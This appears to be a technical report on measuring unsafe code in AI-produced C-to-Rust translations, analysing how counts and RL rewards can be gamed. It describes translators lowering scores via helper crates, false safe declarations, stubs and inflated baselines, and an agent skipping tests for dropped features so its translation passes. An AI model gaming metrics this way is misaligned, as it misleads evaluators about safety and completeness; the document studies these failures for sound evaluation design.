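Like other counters built into the compiler, the tool leaves out code that the build settings exclude. One of TRACTOR's larger test projects, based on the cryptographic library SPHINCS+, supports several configurations. An evaluator would have to count each configuration separately, because a translator's output could have a low count in one and a high count in another.

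### Changes that still lower it

Moving operations to a helper crate can still lower the operation count, because the count covers only the code inside the measurement boundary. Falsely declaring a foreign function safe can also lower it, as can replacing a loop with one call to the C library. To show how much damage a single call can do, Wallach describes a C program that uses `strcpy` to copy a password into an eight-byte buffer, where a long password overwrites the variable that records whether the login succeeded. In a direct Rust translation, that copy would count as one unsafe operation, whatever the length of the password.

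The count also falls when a translator removes `unsafe` from a function's signature, because calls to that function no longer count. In the "hello world" program, removing it from `main_0` and putting an `unsafe` block around the call to `printf` lowers the count from two to one. This is a good change because `main_0` takes no arguments and always prints the same valid string. The same change to the greeting program also lowers the count by one, from four to three, but it makes `main_0` unsound because safe code could now pass it an invalid raw pointer.

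The effect grows with the number of callers. Suppose 20 functions each call `take` once, and each has a raw pointer and a length to pass. The table shows the unsafe operations in `take` and in those 20 calls.

| Version | In `take` | In the 20 calls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, marked `unsafe` | 4 | 20 | 24 |
| Safe signature, raw pointer, block in the body | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Slice parameter, callers build slices from raw pointers | 0 | 20 | 20 |
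| Slice parameter, callers already have slices | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second version scores 4 but is unsound, while the third scores 20 and is sound if the callers build their slices correctly. A translator that converts one function at a time will probably produce the third version before the fourth. If it always keeps the version with the lowest count at each step, it will choose the second and may stop there.

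The laboratory also has reviewers grade how idiomatic a translation is, which can catch this. They grade six areas on five levels each, and one area covers error handling and unsafe code. Unsafe code without comments explaining why it is correct is a sign of level 1, and unsafe code hidden in a safe function without a documented boundary is a sign of level 2. To reach level 4, a translation has to minimise unsafe code and put it behind a safe interface with documented conditions.

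Any warning from Clippy's "correctness" group also limits this grade to level 2. That group includes `not_unsafe_ptr_arg_deref`, which flags safe public functions that dereference a raw-pointer parameter. The unsound `take` would therefore have a low operation count, but it would get a poor grade for unsafe code if it is public or a reviewer notices that it is unsound.

### Necessary and needless operations

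Okhravi and colleagues say that their tool cannot determine whether a program needed a particular unsafe operation. Some programs cannot be written entirely in safe Rust, such as those that contain inline assembly or call a C library.

TRACTOR's tests include both executables and libraries, which need different amounts of unsafe code. A translated executable only has to behave like the original, so the translator can change any function inside it. A translated library has to keep the names and signatures of the C functions. A library function that takes only numbers may need no unsafe operations in its body, but one that has to read memory through a pointer argument needs at least one.

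The same count can therefore mean different things. The first set of tests, Battery 01, consists almost entirely of programs that use no heap memory or parallel execution and are easy to express in Rust's type system. Five unsafe operations in an executable from this set would suggest a poor translation, because most of the C library functions it uses have Rust equivalents, but five might be the minimum for a library with five functions that take pointers.

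Intel, one of the companies in TRACTOR, has a translator called IDEAS whose output shows both kinds of operation side by side. *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) prints two functions that the tool generated to convert a linked list between C and Rust. The first, `c_to_r`, has two unsafe operations. It dereferences a raw pointer and calls itself for the next item in the list. The dereference is necessary because the list comes from C as a raw pointer.

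The second function, `r_to_c`, goes the other way. A simplified version looks like this:

```rust
unsafe fn r_to_c(item: &Item) -> *mut CItem {
    let next = match &item.next {
        Some(n) => unsafe { r_to_c(n) },
        None => std::ptr::null_mut(),
    };
    Box::into_raw(Box::new(CItem { next, value: item.value }))
}
```

Arvinte and Cornelius say that both functions must use `unsafe` because they cross the boundary with C. But the only unsafe operation in `r_to_c` is its call to itself, which is unsafe only because the function is marked `unsafe`. Everything else in it, including `Box::into_raw`, is safe. Deleting both `unsafe` keywords from `r_to_c` would lower its count from one to zero and leave it sound. The operation count for the pair is three, and a reader can't tell from that total that one of the three is needless.

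To narrow down which unsafe operations are necessary, evaluators could list those in a library's C-compatible functions separately. Any unsafe operation elsewhere in the library would then need its own justification. This wouldn't establish whether the operations in the C-compatible functions were necessary, because a translator can put a whole program's logic in those functions.

### A safe function that nothing calls

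Okhravi and colleagues found this problem in at least one translation, the library mentioned earlier whose unsafe wrapper never calls the safe function. A version of `take` with the same fault could look like this:

```rust
fn take_safe(xs: &mut [i32]) -> i32 {
    let mut s = 0;
    for x in xs {
        s += *x;
        *x = 0;
    }
    s
}

#[no_mangle]
pub unsafe extern "C" fn take(p: *mut i32, n: usize) -> i32 {
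    let mut s = 0;
    for i in 0..n {
        s += *p.add(i);
        *p.add(i) = 0;
    }
    s
}
```

In a proper wrapper, the body of `take` would be a single line, `take_safe(std::slice::from_raw_parts_mut(p, n))`, plus a null check. The table compares three translations: the unsafe `take` alone, the proper wrapper, and the code above. The line counts cover only function bodies.

| Count | Unsafe `take` alone | Proper wrapper | Unused safe function |
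|---|---|---|---|
| Word `unsafe` | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unsafe blocks | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe functions | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Unsafe lines | 6 of 6 | 1 of 7 | 6 of 12 |
| Raw-pointer declarations | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Raw-pointer dereferences | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Unsafe calls | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Unsafe expressions in cargo-geiger | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Unsafe operations | 4 | 1 | 4 |

Adding the unused function halves the share of unsafe functions and the share of unsafe lines, from 100% to 50%. The translation now has the same share of unsafe functions as the one with a proper wrapper. The number of operations that need `unsafe` stays at four, but the number per function halves, which is a good reason to report the raw number.

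Some of these cases would not show up in the raw count. Suppose the wrapper built a slice from `p` and `n` and then repeated the loop on the slice. It would have one unsafe operation, the same as the proper wrapper, and Rust would check the same accesses. The duplicated loop would still make maintenance harder, because a later fix to `take_safe` would not reach the C programs that call `take`. Okhravi and colleagues say that distinguishing wrappers that only convert types from wrappers that also contain program logic takes higher-level reasoning and can't be automated.

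The compiler normally warns about a private function that nothing calls, and the laboratory's automated checks collect compiler warnings. But the attribute `allow(dead_code)` turns that warning off, and C2Rust's "hello world" begins with it. Okhravi and colleagues admit that Clippy's lint counts can be "gamed" by overusing `allow` attributes.

### Why the laboratory adds a description

The laboratory reports the raw number of operations together with a description of the unsafe code. With the description, readers could distinguish, for example, between a library whose 40 operations all convert arguments from C and an executable whose 40 operations index into arrays that safe Rust could have handled. Subtracting the necessary operations would give a single number, but someone would have to judge which were necessary, and readers couldn't check that judgement from the result.

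However, descriptions take time and depend on the reviewer. TRACTOR's largest project so far, a modified version of the Git library libgit2, has about 100,000 lines of C. At that size, reviewers will probably have to describe groups of operations or a sample of them, and could miss an unused function like `take_safe`.

The evaluators separately examine how a translation handles undefined behaviour in the original C. If a C program passes a length of six for an array of five integers, a translation can keep the faulty access in unsafe code, stop with an error, or silently do something else. Okhravi and colleagues consider a silent change the most dangerous and leave open which of the other two is better.

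The operation count could conflict with the laboratory's definition of correctness, which requires the same output as the compiled C program, even if that output came from undefined behaviour. Safe Rust would panic at the sixth integer, so a translator could match the C program more closely by keeping the unsafe operations. For now, the automated scoring avoids this conflict by skipping tests known to involve undefined behaviour.

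### What the TRACTOR teams have published

Six teams started work in June 2025. Wallach's progress report charts translation failures and idiomatic quality, but not unsafe operations. Wallach says it is too early to name winners or losers. The benchmark report by Okhravi and colleagues contains no results because the laboratory publishes them separately.

Farrukh and colleagues cite the laboratory's first evaluation of correctness and safety but repeat only the correctness results. The teams passed between 48.0% and 98.7% of the programs in Battery 01, averaging 82.2%. Farrukh and colleagues also ran ORBIT on 13 of the programs that the teams had found hardest, and it passed four of five executables and five of eight libraries. They attribute the lower rate for libraries to the benchmark's C compatibility requirements, since they designed ORBIT to avoid calls between Rust and C. The sample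 is small, but it suggests that a translator built to avoid unsafe code can have trouble when some is unavoidable.

Intel reports the most detailed results of any team. IDEAS puts `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]` at the top of every translated module and keeps the unsafe code in separate wrappers for C programs. A language model writes the body of each wrapper, and IDEAS rejects the wrapper if its signature differs from the one the C code requires. Checking the signature alone would not catch a wrapper that repeats the work of the safe function.

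Arvinte and Cornelius tested IDEAS on the 80 projects in Battery 02, which adds heap memory and other features that are harder to express in safe Rust. When IDEAS received test results as feedback during translation, 75 projects passed all their tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 70 with GPT-5.4. Because 68 of the projects are libraries, most of the tested translations needed wrappers. They don't report how many unsafe operations those wrappers contain.

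They also translated libgit2's official command-line example, from about 112,000 lines of C to 116,000 lines of Rust. The result compiled and had no unsafe blocks, but `git blame`, the command that shows who last changed each line of a file, immediately crashed with a controlled panic. IDEAS had left some file-system functions as stubs, which compile but don't do the work. Leaving a function out lowers the count of unsafe operations just as making it safe does. A developer using a coding agent got `git blame` working in eight hours, for about $6.50 in model fees.

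Galois, which helped create C2Rust, leads another team. Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR* promises safe, idiomatic output but gives no figures. None of these accounts includes an operation count, so they can't show which team's translations need the least unsafe code.

Even a count of zero would not prove that a translation is free of memory errors. Hassnain and Stanford (2024) collected short programs that violate memory safety using only safe Rust. On Linux, for example, a program can open `/proc/self/mem` and write to its own memory through ordinary file functions. A translator is unlikely to produce such a write by accident, but the operation count would not include it.

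## Whether lower counts go with fewer memory errors

The argument for counting unsafe code assumes that it is the only source of undefined behaviour in Rust, as Rao and colleagues say, and that every function safe code can call is sound. If both are true, a memory error has to start in unsafe code, so a translation with less of it has fewer places where an error can start, and reviewers have less to read.

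This argument depends on several claims, any of which could be false. Safe code must be unable to corrupt memory on its own. Functions without an `unsafe` marker must be sound, unlike many of the wrappers described above. Reviewers must be able to find the mistakes by reading little besides the unsafe code. For an intermediate count to mean much, each piece of unsafe code must also carry roughly the same risk.

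### Reported memory bugs in Rust programs

There is good evidence that memory errors in Rust require unsafe code. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2020) analysed 186 reports of memory-safety bugs in Rust, including all those in the public CVE list of vulnerabilities by the end of 2020. All but one, a compiler bug, required unsafe code in the program or in a library it used. Many of the bugs were unsound library functions.

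In *Understanding memory and thread safety practices and issues in real-world Rust programs*, Qin, Chen and colleagues (2020) examined 70 memory-safety bugs by hand. Their study covers five libraries and five larger projects, including the browser engine Servo and the operating system Redox. A later poster, *Rethinking Toolchain Design for Rust*, reproduces most of their table of where each bug began and where it took effect.

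| Where the mistake was | Where it took effect | Bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe code | Unsafe code | 23 |
| Safe code | Unsafe code | 31 |
| Unsafe code | Safe code | 15 |

These rows add up to 69. The remaining bug probably predates Rust's first stable release, because the poster's finding that all memory bugs involve unsafe code covers only stable versions.

Both studies support treating a count of zero as a sign of fewer memory errors, as long as the count includes the program's libraries. They provide much less evidence about other counts. Both examined known bugs to see whether unsafe code was involved, so they can't show whether a program with 1,000 unsafe operations has more bugs than one with 500. The programs also date from 2020 or earlier, when people wrote nearly all Rust by hand. C2Rust's output has far more unsafe code than those programs, most of it translated from C that has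 been in use for years.

### Mistakes outside the unsafe code

In 31 of the 70 bugs, the mistake was in safe code and only its effect was in unsafe code. This was true of 17 of the 21 buffer overflows. A call to the original `take` can fail in the same way:

```rust
let n = xs.len() + 1;
let s = unsafe { take(xs.as_mut_ptr(), n) };
```

The mistake is the `+ 1` in the first line, which is safe code. Deleting it removes the memory error but leaves every count of unsafe code unchanged. A reviewer who reads only the unsafe block sees a normal call and would have to trace `n` back to find the problem.

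The relevant code can be even further away, as in Microsoft's example of a method that dereferences a pointer stored by other functions in the module. A reviewer therefore has to check all the code that could break the conditions for safe use, and a count of unsafe lines or operations doesn't measure how much code that is.

The 15 bugs in the table's last row showed the opposite pattern. *RustGo* (2026), which presents a tool for finding memory bugs by running programs on generated inputs, explains how this can happen. If unsafe code frees memory that a safe reference still points to, safe code can read the freed memory through that reference. The crash may occur in a function with no unsafe code, so someone sorting crashes by location would attribute the bug to the wrong code.

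### Bindings with few unsafe public functions

Crustify's bindings had memory errors even though very few of their public functions were unsafe. Of the functions that Momeu and colleagues expect people to use, 1.6% are unsafe in the libgit2 binding and 0.4% in the binding for the video library ffmpeg. Review agents found 8 defects that caused undefined behaviour in the libgit2 binding and 13 in the ffmpeg binding, and wrote a program to reproduce each one. The percentages are for the repaired bindings, but they were already low before the repairs, since the reviewers removed only three unsafe public functions from the libgit2 binding and five from the ffmpeg binding.

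Safe code could trigger six of the libgit2 defects and four of the ffmpeg ones. The others required a call to an unsafe function, but occurred even when the caller met all of that function's documented conditions. Six of the 13 ffmpeg defects were not memory errors but arithmetic overflows in the C code, and C leaves the behavior of such overflows undefined.

A Git repository identifies files and commits by either SHA-1 hashes or the longer SHA-256 hashes. One libgit2 defect let a program use safe functions to insert a SHA-256 identifier into a SHA-1 repository's tree, which made the C code write past the end of a buffer. The repaired wrapper rejects the identifier. This check needs no unsafe code, so the repair can leave the counts unchanged, as some of Bun's repairs would.

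Momeu and colleagues also ran their reviewing agents on git2-rs, the volunteers' binding for libgit2. The agents reviewed 19 of its 64 source files in 1.4 hours, for $44, and found 25 defects that safe code could trigger. The researchers are withholding the details until the maintainers have fixed the defects, so outsiders can't yet check the findings.

| Binding | Unsafe public functions | Lines in unsafe blocks | Defects found that safe code could trigger |
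|---|---|---|---|
| Crustify, ffmpeg | 0.4% | 17% | 4 |
| git2-rs | 0.8% | 23% | 25, in 19 of 64 files |
| Crustify, libgit2 | 1.6% | 17% | 6 |

git2-rs has half the share of unsafe functions of Crustify's libgit2 binding but at least four times as many known defects. The share of unsafe lines fits better, since git2-rs is highest on both measures. Three bindings are too few to establish a pattern, though, and Crustify's developers ran all the reviews. In 42 of the 106 review batches for their own bindings, the reviewer did not run on a different model from the agents that wrote the code, so it may have missed the same things they did.

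A binding can also have few unsafe functions because it leaves out `unsafe` markers it needs. In ffmpeg-next, a community binding, 0.6% of public functions are unsafe by the same measure, but 11 public functions not marked unsafe take a raw pointer. One of them, `RateIter::new`, creates an iterator that later dereferences the pointer, so safe code can cause undefined behaviour by passing an arbitrary address.

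### Repairs that raise the count

McCormack, Sunshine and Aldrich (2024), in *A Study of Undefined Behavior Across Foreign Function Boundaries in Rust Libraries*, looked for errors in published libraries that call C or C++. They built MiriLLI, which connects Miri to an interpreter for compiled C code so it can follow a pointer from Rust into C and back. They ran it on 9,130 tests from 957 libraries and found 46 bugs in 37 of the libraries.

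By December 2024, 28 of the bugs had confirmed fixes, and nobody had identified any of the 46 as a security vulnerability. Most were in libraries with fewer than 100 downloads a day, but three were in libraries with more than 10,000.

All these libraries call foreign functions and therefore depend on unsafe code, which fits the argument for counting. But some of the repairs added unsafe operations. One was in flate2, a compression library that the Rust Project maintains. The following simplified code shows the change:

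```rust
// Before: `stream` is a Box<Stream>
unsafe {
    self.stream.data = 0;
    ffi::compress(self.stream.as_mut());
}

// After: `stream` is a *mut Stream
unsafe {
    (*self.stream).data = 0;
    ffi::compress(self.stream);
}
```

When the program starts, the C library stores a copy of the pointer to the stream. Rust's aliasing rules require a `Box` to be the only route to its memory, so writing through the `Box` makes C's copy invalid. The C function then reads through that copy, which is undefined behaviour. Raw pointers don't have this requirement, so using one for every access fixes the problem.

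The repair adds a raw pointer field and a dereference, which raises the number of unsafe operations in this code from one to two. Freeing the memory at the end also takes an extra unsafe call. The faulty version therefore looks safer by all these counts. A tool that replaces raw pointers whenever the program still compiles and passes its tests could turn the correct version back into the faulty one.

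Another ten bugs came from treating a read-only reference as a writable pointer, which C code then wrote through. In seven of them, the Rust code did this with casts. These casts are safe operations, so the operation count includes the foreign call but not the casts.

### Translations with almost no unsafe code

The studies discussed so far concern hand-written code and bindings. In *SafeTrans*, Farrukh, Coskun and colleagues (2026) had six language models translate 2,653 short C programs, mostly solutions to contest problems. They also checked the C versions with ESBMC, a tool that explores a program's possible states up to a set limit. It found 10,375 potential vulnerabilities, with at least one in about 70% of the programs.

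| Flaw in the C programs | Instances |
|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 3,258 |
| Array index out of bounds | 2,951 |
| Arithmetic overflow | 2,859 |
| Null-pointer dereference | 753 |
| Other listed types | 518 |

Depending on the model, only 0.89% to 4.4% of the translations contained unsafe blocks. Farrukh and colleagues ran Miri and two other checkers, Rudra and RAPx, on the Rust code, and none of them reported a problem. (They also say that 9.77% of all translations dereference a raw pointer, which is hard to reconcile with the share that contains unsafe blocks unless many use unsafe functions instead.)

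This result supports the argument for counting. The C programs had thousands of out-of-bounds errors, and where a translation uses ordinary Rust arrays, a bad index causes a panic instead of corrupting memory. The evidence would be stronger if Farrukh and colleagues had run the translations on the inputs that triggered the C flaws, but they found that ESBMC's output sometimes lacked the full sequence of steps needed to do this.

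They then checked some translations by hand for two kinds of flaw. Arithmetic overflows often persisted, because Rust's release builds don't check for them by default and only 0.15% of correct translations used functions that do. Safe Rust allows such overflows, so a count of unsafe code need not include them.

The other kind was null-pointer dereferences. In one example, GPT-4o translated a C program that stores sorted keys in a tree. To insert a key, the C code counts down from the last position and moves each existing key along by one. The model wrote this loop as a reversed Rust range from the last position to the insertion point. But Rust ranges only count upwards, so inserting at position 0 with one existing key gives the range `1..0`, which is empty even when reversed. The loop never runs, one pointer stays null, and the program crashes when it later dereferences it.

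Farrukh and colleagues describe this as a C vulnerability that carried over into Rust, but their explanation suggests the model created the error. The mistake is in safe code (the bounds of a range), as in the 31 bugs in Qin and colleagues' table. Correcting the range would not change the count of unsafe operations.

### Corrupting memory without `unsafe`

A program can also corrupt memory without any unsafe code of its own if the compiler has a bug. The exception in Xu and colleagues' sample was a compiler bug that let safe code extend the lifetime of a reference. The open-source project cve-rs, by Speykious and other contributors, uses the same kind of bug to cause memory errors in safe Rust.

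The trick starts with a harmless function that takes a reference and returns it with a shorter lifetime. The compiler allows this because the type of another parameter implies that the original lifetime is longer. The program then stores the function in a variable with a slightly different type, and the compiler no longer checks that condition. When the program calls the function through the variable, it can get back a reference that the compiler treats as valid for the whole program, even though the target doesn't last that long. Safe code can then free the target and keep reading it.

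Such a program scores zero on every count of unsafe code, and `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]` doesn't reject it. Whether the trick works depends on the compiler version, so evaluators who want to rule it out have to test the trick on the version they use to build the translations.

The Linux example in Hassnain and Stanford's collection, writing to `/proc/self/mem`, doesn't rely on a compiler bug. The compiler can't distinguish this file from an ordinary one, and whether the write succeeds depends on system permissions rather than the Rust version.

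Both methods take deliberate effort, so they matter mainly when someone has a reason to make unsafe code look safe. The compiler bugs that the first method exploits may be a wider problem, since Xu and colleagues found more than 200 reports of unsoundness filed with the Rust compiler project.

### Miri and sanitizers

Evaluators can run a program and look for memory errors, instead of counting code that might cause them. Miri interprets Rust code and tracks which memory each pointer may use. Sanitizers add checks to the program when the compiler builds it. The table summarises what Momeu and colleagues say about these tools and gives the number of git2-rs defects that each one confirmed.

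| Tool | What it detects | Main limit | Defects confirmed in git2-rs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miri | Undefined behaviour in Rust code, including broken aliasing rules | Doesn't check foreign code and runs very slowly | 2 |
| AddressSanitizer | Out-of-bounds accesses and use of freed memory, in Rust and C | Doesn't check aliasing rules | 15, with the next tool |
| UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer | Operations that C leaves undefined, such as signed overflow | Doesn't check aliasing rules | 15, with the previous tool |
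| ThreadSanitizer | Data races | Needs a separate build | 4 |
| BorrowSanitizer | Broken aliasing rules, including those that C code breaks | Still in development, with some false alarms | 4 |

All these tools find only errors that occur while they are watching, so a test that calls `take` with the correct length reveals nothing.

High test coverage doesn't solve this problem. Before the reviewers added their own tests, the tests for Crustify's bindings covered about 97% of the Rust lines for libgit2 and 98% for ffmpeg. Each batch of work also had to pass its tests under three sanitizers. The reviewers still found the 8 and 13 defects. The SHA-256 overflow, for example, occurs only with an unusual combination of inputs, so a test can run every line of the function without triggering it.

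The tools also leave a lot of code unchecked. Miri could run only 29% of the libgit2 binding's tests and 26% of the ffmpeg binding's, because the rest call foreign functions. MiriLLI can follow such calls, but 61% of its runs stopped at an operation it didn't support and only 19% passed. The libraries that McCormack and colleagues tested therefore probably contain more bugs than the 46 they found.

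Even for code that runs, the tools can differ on what counts as an error. Suppose a program passes `take` a pointer to the first five integers of an array of ten, with a length of 6. The function overwrites the sixth integer, which may belong to another part of the program. AddressSanitizer doesn't report this, because the sixth integer is inside the same allocation. Miri's result depends on which proposed set of aliasing rules it uses. The older set, Stacked Borrows, forbids going past the borrowed part of the array, while the newer Tree Borrows allows any access within the allocation. In the MiriLLI study, 90 tests broke the older rules in foreign code, but 59 of those did not break the newer ones.

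Despite these limits, a reported error is much better evidence than a high unsafe count, because it comes with an input that makes the program go wrong. A clean result is harder to interpret, so evaluators who report one should also state how many tests the tool completed and what share of the unsafe code those tests ran.

### Comparing counts with detected errors

Finding out whether lower counts go with fewer memory errors would require measuring both in the same translations. Many of the translation papers described above compare the translation's output with the original program's, which can miss memory errors. The comparison of Crustify's bindings with git2-rs includes both counts and detected errors, but all three bindings still run the original C code.

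A better test would translate each of a set of C programs in several ways and run all the versions under the same tools with the same inputs. Comparing versions of the same program matters because larger programs tend to have both more unsafe code and more errors. Across different programs, the two counts could rise together even if removing unsafe code from a program did not make it safer.

The inputs should include some that trigger known errors in the C originals. SafeTrans's 10,375 flaws would be a useful starting point, although researchers would first have to turn ESBMC's results into complete inputs. For each input, they could record whether the Rust version corrupts memory, panics, returns an error or gives a plausible but wrong answer. They would also have to check that each version still has all the original's features, because leaving out a difficult function lowers both the unsafe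 count and the number of errors.

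## What happens when a count becomes a penalty

A count that only appears in a results table has no effect on the code it describes. Once developers reward a translator for lowering the count, every rewrite that lowers it pays, including rewrites that leave the program as dangerous as before. A simple formula shows how much each version of `take` would earn:

R = T × (1 − 0.5 × U / U₀)

T is 1 if the translation compiles and passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. U₀ and U are the counts of unsafe code before and after the rewrite. A working translation earns 0.5 if the count stays the same and 1 if it falls to zero.

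Multiplying by T gives a broken program a score of zero, so EvoC2Rust's code that didn't compile would score zero here, despite its low counts. Adding the two parts would be riskier. *SecureCodeRL* (2026), which trains models to write Python, gives a weight of 0.6 to test results and 0.4 to a clean report from the security scanner Bandit. If the first part is the share of tests passed, a program that fails every test but gets a clean Bandit report scores 0.4.

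### What each version of `take` earns

The table applies the formula to three counts, assuming every version passes its tests. In the helper-crate version, the unsound `take` has moved to a crate that the count leaves out.

| Version of `take` | Dereferences | Unsafe calls | Unsafe operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| `read` and `write` | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| `wrapping_add` | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
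| `memset` for the zeroing | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Slice built inside the function | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| Helper crate | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Slice parameter | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A penalty on dereferences gives `read` and `write` the same reward as a slice, although only the slice adds a bounds check. A penalty on unsafe calls gives `read` and `write` the same reward as a program that fails its tests, and gives `wrapping_add` the full reward. A penalty on the operation count ranks the versions more sensibly, but it still rewards `wrapping_add` and `memset`, which remove no risk. The helper crate gets the same reward as the slice parameter, the only version in which the compiler checks every access.

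The operation count looks worse as a penalty when callers are included. In the earlier example with 20 callers, the original program had 24 unsafe operations. Giving `take` a safe signature but keeping the raw pointer made the function unsound, yet this version left 4 operations and would earn 0.92. Giving `take` a slice parameter and letting the callers build the slices left 20 operations and would earn only 0.58.

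The formula can also penalize real progress. When CROWN converted the interpreter lil, dereferences fell by 55% but calls in unsafe code rose by 87%. That result would score 0.77 under a penalty on dereferences and 0.07 under one on calls. If the calls had more than doubled, the score under the calls penalty would have been negative, which is lower than the score for failing the tests. A floor at zero keeps a translation that passes the tests from scoring below one that fails them.

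If the translator writes the first draft itself, it can also game U₀ by adding unsafe operations to that draft and then removing them. Reducing eight unsafe operations to four earns a reward of 0.75, while writing four from the start earns 0.5. Using C2Rust's output as a fixed baseline removes this incentive.

### Combining counts, or banning unsafe code

A developer might try to close these loopholes by using several counts. The next table compares three ways of doing so. The first puts the sum of dereferences and unsafe calls into the formula. The second calculates a separate reward for each of those two counts and uses the lower one. The third is a ban, which gives a reward of 1 to a working program with no unsafe operations and 0 to anything else.

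| Version of `take` | Sum | Worse of the two | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| `read` and `write` | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| `wrapping_add` | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |
| `memset` for the zeroing | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0 |
| `wrapping_add` and "safe" `memset` | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Slice built inside the function | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Helper crate | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Slice parameter | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

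The sum gives the same rewards as the operation count, because `take` has no other kinds of unsafe operation. With more counts in the sum, the largest ones dominate it. In C2Rust's output for the seven coreutils programs, the five counts in *ENCRUST* add up to 93,772, of which casts make up 29% and dereferences 4%. The easiest way to lower such a sum is to delete redundant casts like `0 as libc::c_int`, which would lower it about eight times as much as removing every dereference. Dividing each count by its starting value before adding them keeps the largest counts from dominating.

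Keeping the worse reward is stricter, because exchanging one kind of unsafe operation for another no longer improves the reward. Of the dangerous versions that stay in the crate, only the one that falsely declares `memset` safe still scores as well as the slice. The translator could also declare `memcpy` safe and use it for the reads, which would bring both counts for `take` to zero.

A ban enforced with `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]` should reject that false declaration, but it doesn't apply to the helper crate. It also gives no credit for partial progress, so building a slice inside the function scores no higher than leaving the original code unchanged.

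Leaving code out improves the score under all of these schemes. In the *ENCRUST* evaluation, the coreutils tests ran only 314 of 1,210 functions. A translator could replace the other 896 with empty stubs, and T would still be 1.

### How training turns rewards into habits

The two 2026 papers that train C-to-Rust translators by reinforcement learning, by Luo and colleagues and Feng and colleagues, both use a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several translations of the same program, eight in Luo and colleagues' case, and each one receives a reward. GRPO then calculates an advantage for each translation:

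advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes translations with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a group consists of the first six versions in the earlier table, with rewards from the operation count. The rewards have a mean of 0.71 and a standard deviation of 0.19. The original and the version with `read` and `write` each get an advantage of −1.12, `memset` gets −0.45, `wrapping_add` 0.22, the slice 0.89 and the helper crate 1.57. Training would favour the helper crate over the slice and make `wrapping_add` slightly more likely.

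Reducing the weight of the penalty has no effect when all six versions pass the tests. Changing 0.5 in the formula to 0.05 shrinks the standard deviation and the differences between rewards by the same factor, so the advantages stay the same. A smaller weight matters only in groups where some versions fail, because passing the tests then counts for more relative to the penalty.

If every translation in a group earns the same reward, the model has no difference to learn from. This would happen often under a ban, at least while the model can't yet write a fully safe version. It can also happen when every program passes. In the pilot evaluation of *SecureCodeRL*, Bandit found nothing wrong with any of the generated programs, so the security part of the reward was always 1 and couldn't favour one program over another.

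Training can also reinforce only the rewrites that a model tries. A translator that returns a single file can't create a new crate, but an agent with access to the whole project can. The tables show what a model would gain from each rewrite, but not how likely the model is to try it.

### What the two papers reward

Neither paper's reward includes a term for unsafe code. Luo and colleagues combine two scores with equal weight. The first is the share of tests the translation passes, or −1 if it doesn't compile or passes none. A language model writes five test inputs for each C program. The second score comes from another model, which they trained to predict how well a line of reasoning leads to translations that pass. They encourage safe code only indirectly, by collecting training examples with prompts that recommend references over raw pointers.

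Luo and colleagues do measure unsafe code afterwards. The table shows the share of translated functions that contain it, for 100 functions from Huawei's products and 107 from the Linux kernel. The "before" figures are for models that had been fine-tuned on examples but not trained with reinforcement learning.

| Model | Functions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | Huawei | 11.00% | 5.00% |
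| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | Linux | 9.35% | 10.28% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Huawei | 10.00% | 19.00% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Linux | 27.10% | 24.30% |
| CodeGemma 7B | Huawei | 7.00% | 3.00% |
| CodeGemma 7B | Linux | 4.67% | 8.41% |

The share of unsafe functions rose in three comparisons and fell in three, so reinforcement learning had no consistent effect. Luo and colleagues report an average reduction of about 13 percentage points, but that compares their system with all the baselines, most of which only prompt a model. The share of unsafe lines fell in five of the six comparisons, including two where the share of unsafe functions rose. Any test of an unsafe-code penalty will need a control group like this, because the figures can move by as much as nine points without a penalty.

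Adding a penalty to this training might have changed very little, because it would almost never have applied. The training programs are contest problems, and on 515 similar problems the two fine-tuned Qwen models produced no unsafe code, while CodeGemma produced it in about four. A penalty would apply more often to the kernel and Huawei functions, but they have no tests, so nobody could calculate T for them.

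Feng and colleagues add a compilation score to a correctness score, again with equal weight. The compilation score is 1 / (1 + the number of compiler errors). The correctness score is the share of unit tests the code passes or, if it can't run on its own, its similarity to a reference translation.

For code with unit tests, this formula gives a higher reward to a stub that compiles than to a complete translation with a single compiler error. The stub earns 1 + 0 = 1 even if it fails every test. The translation's tests can't run, so it earns 0.5 + 0 = 0.5, even if fixing the error would make it correct and raise its reward to 2. The formula creates this incentive, but that doesn't show that their model learned to write stubs. Luo and colleagues' test score avoids the problem by giving −1 in both cases.

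### A counter for agents and a gate for a translator

RustPrint's agents receive a count of unsafe code as feedback while they work, which pushes them to lower it even without training. RustPrint's results also show how weak T can be when the tests come from the translator. According to *Documentation-Guided Agentic Codebase Migration from C to Rust*, the agent that converted the C tests to Rust tended to skip tests for features that the translation had dropped. The researchers therefore also adapted the tests made for RustPrint's translation to run on Claude Code's, and vice versa. Claude Code's translation of libfixmath, an arithmetic library, passed 100% of the tests made for it but only 45% of those made for RustPrint's.

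Claude Code's translations would score very well on a reward based on their own tests and on the share of public functions that don't need `unsafe`, which was 99%. But they preserved only about half of the original features by the researchers' measure. That measure calls for some caution, because language models compute it by comparing documentation, and RustPrint uses it to refine its own translations. The tests support the same conclusion, however.

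In Intel's IDEAS, the `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]` line makes the compiler reject unsafe code. If a piece of the main translation doesn't compile, IDEAS prompts the model for another attempt, up to a set limit. Arvinte and Cornelius never saw more than four failed attempts in a row during the libgit2 translation, which covered about 4,600 functions, data types and other definitions. The check is an effective way to get code without unsafe blocks.

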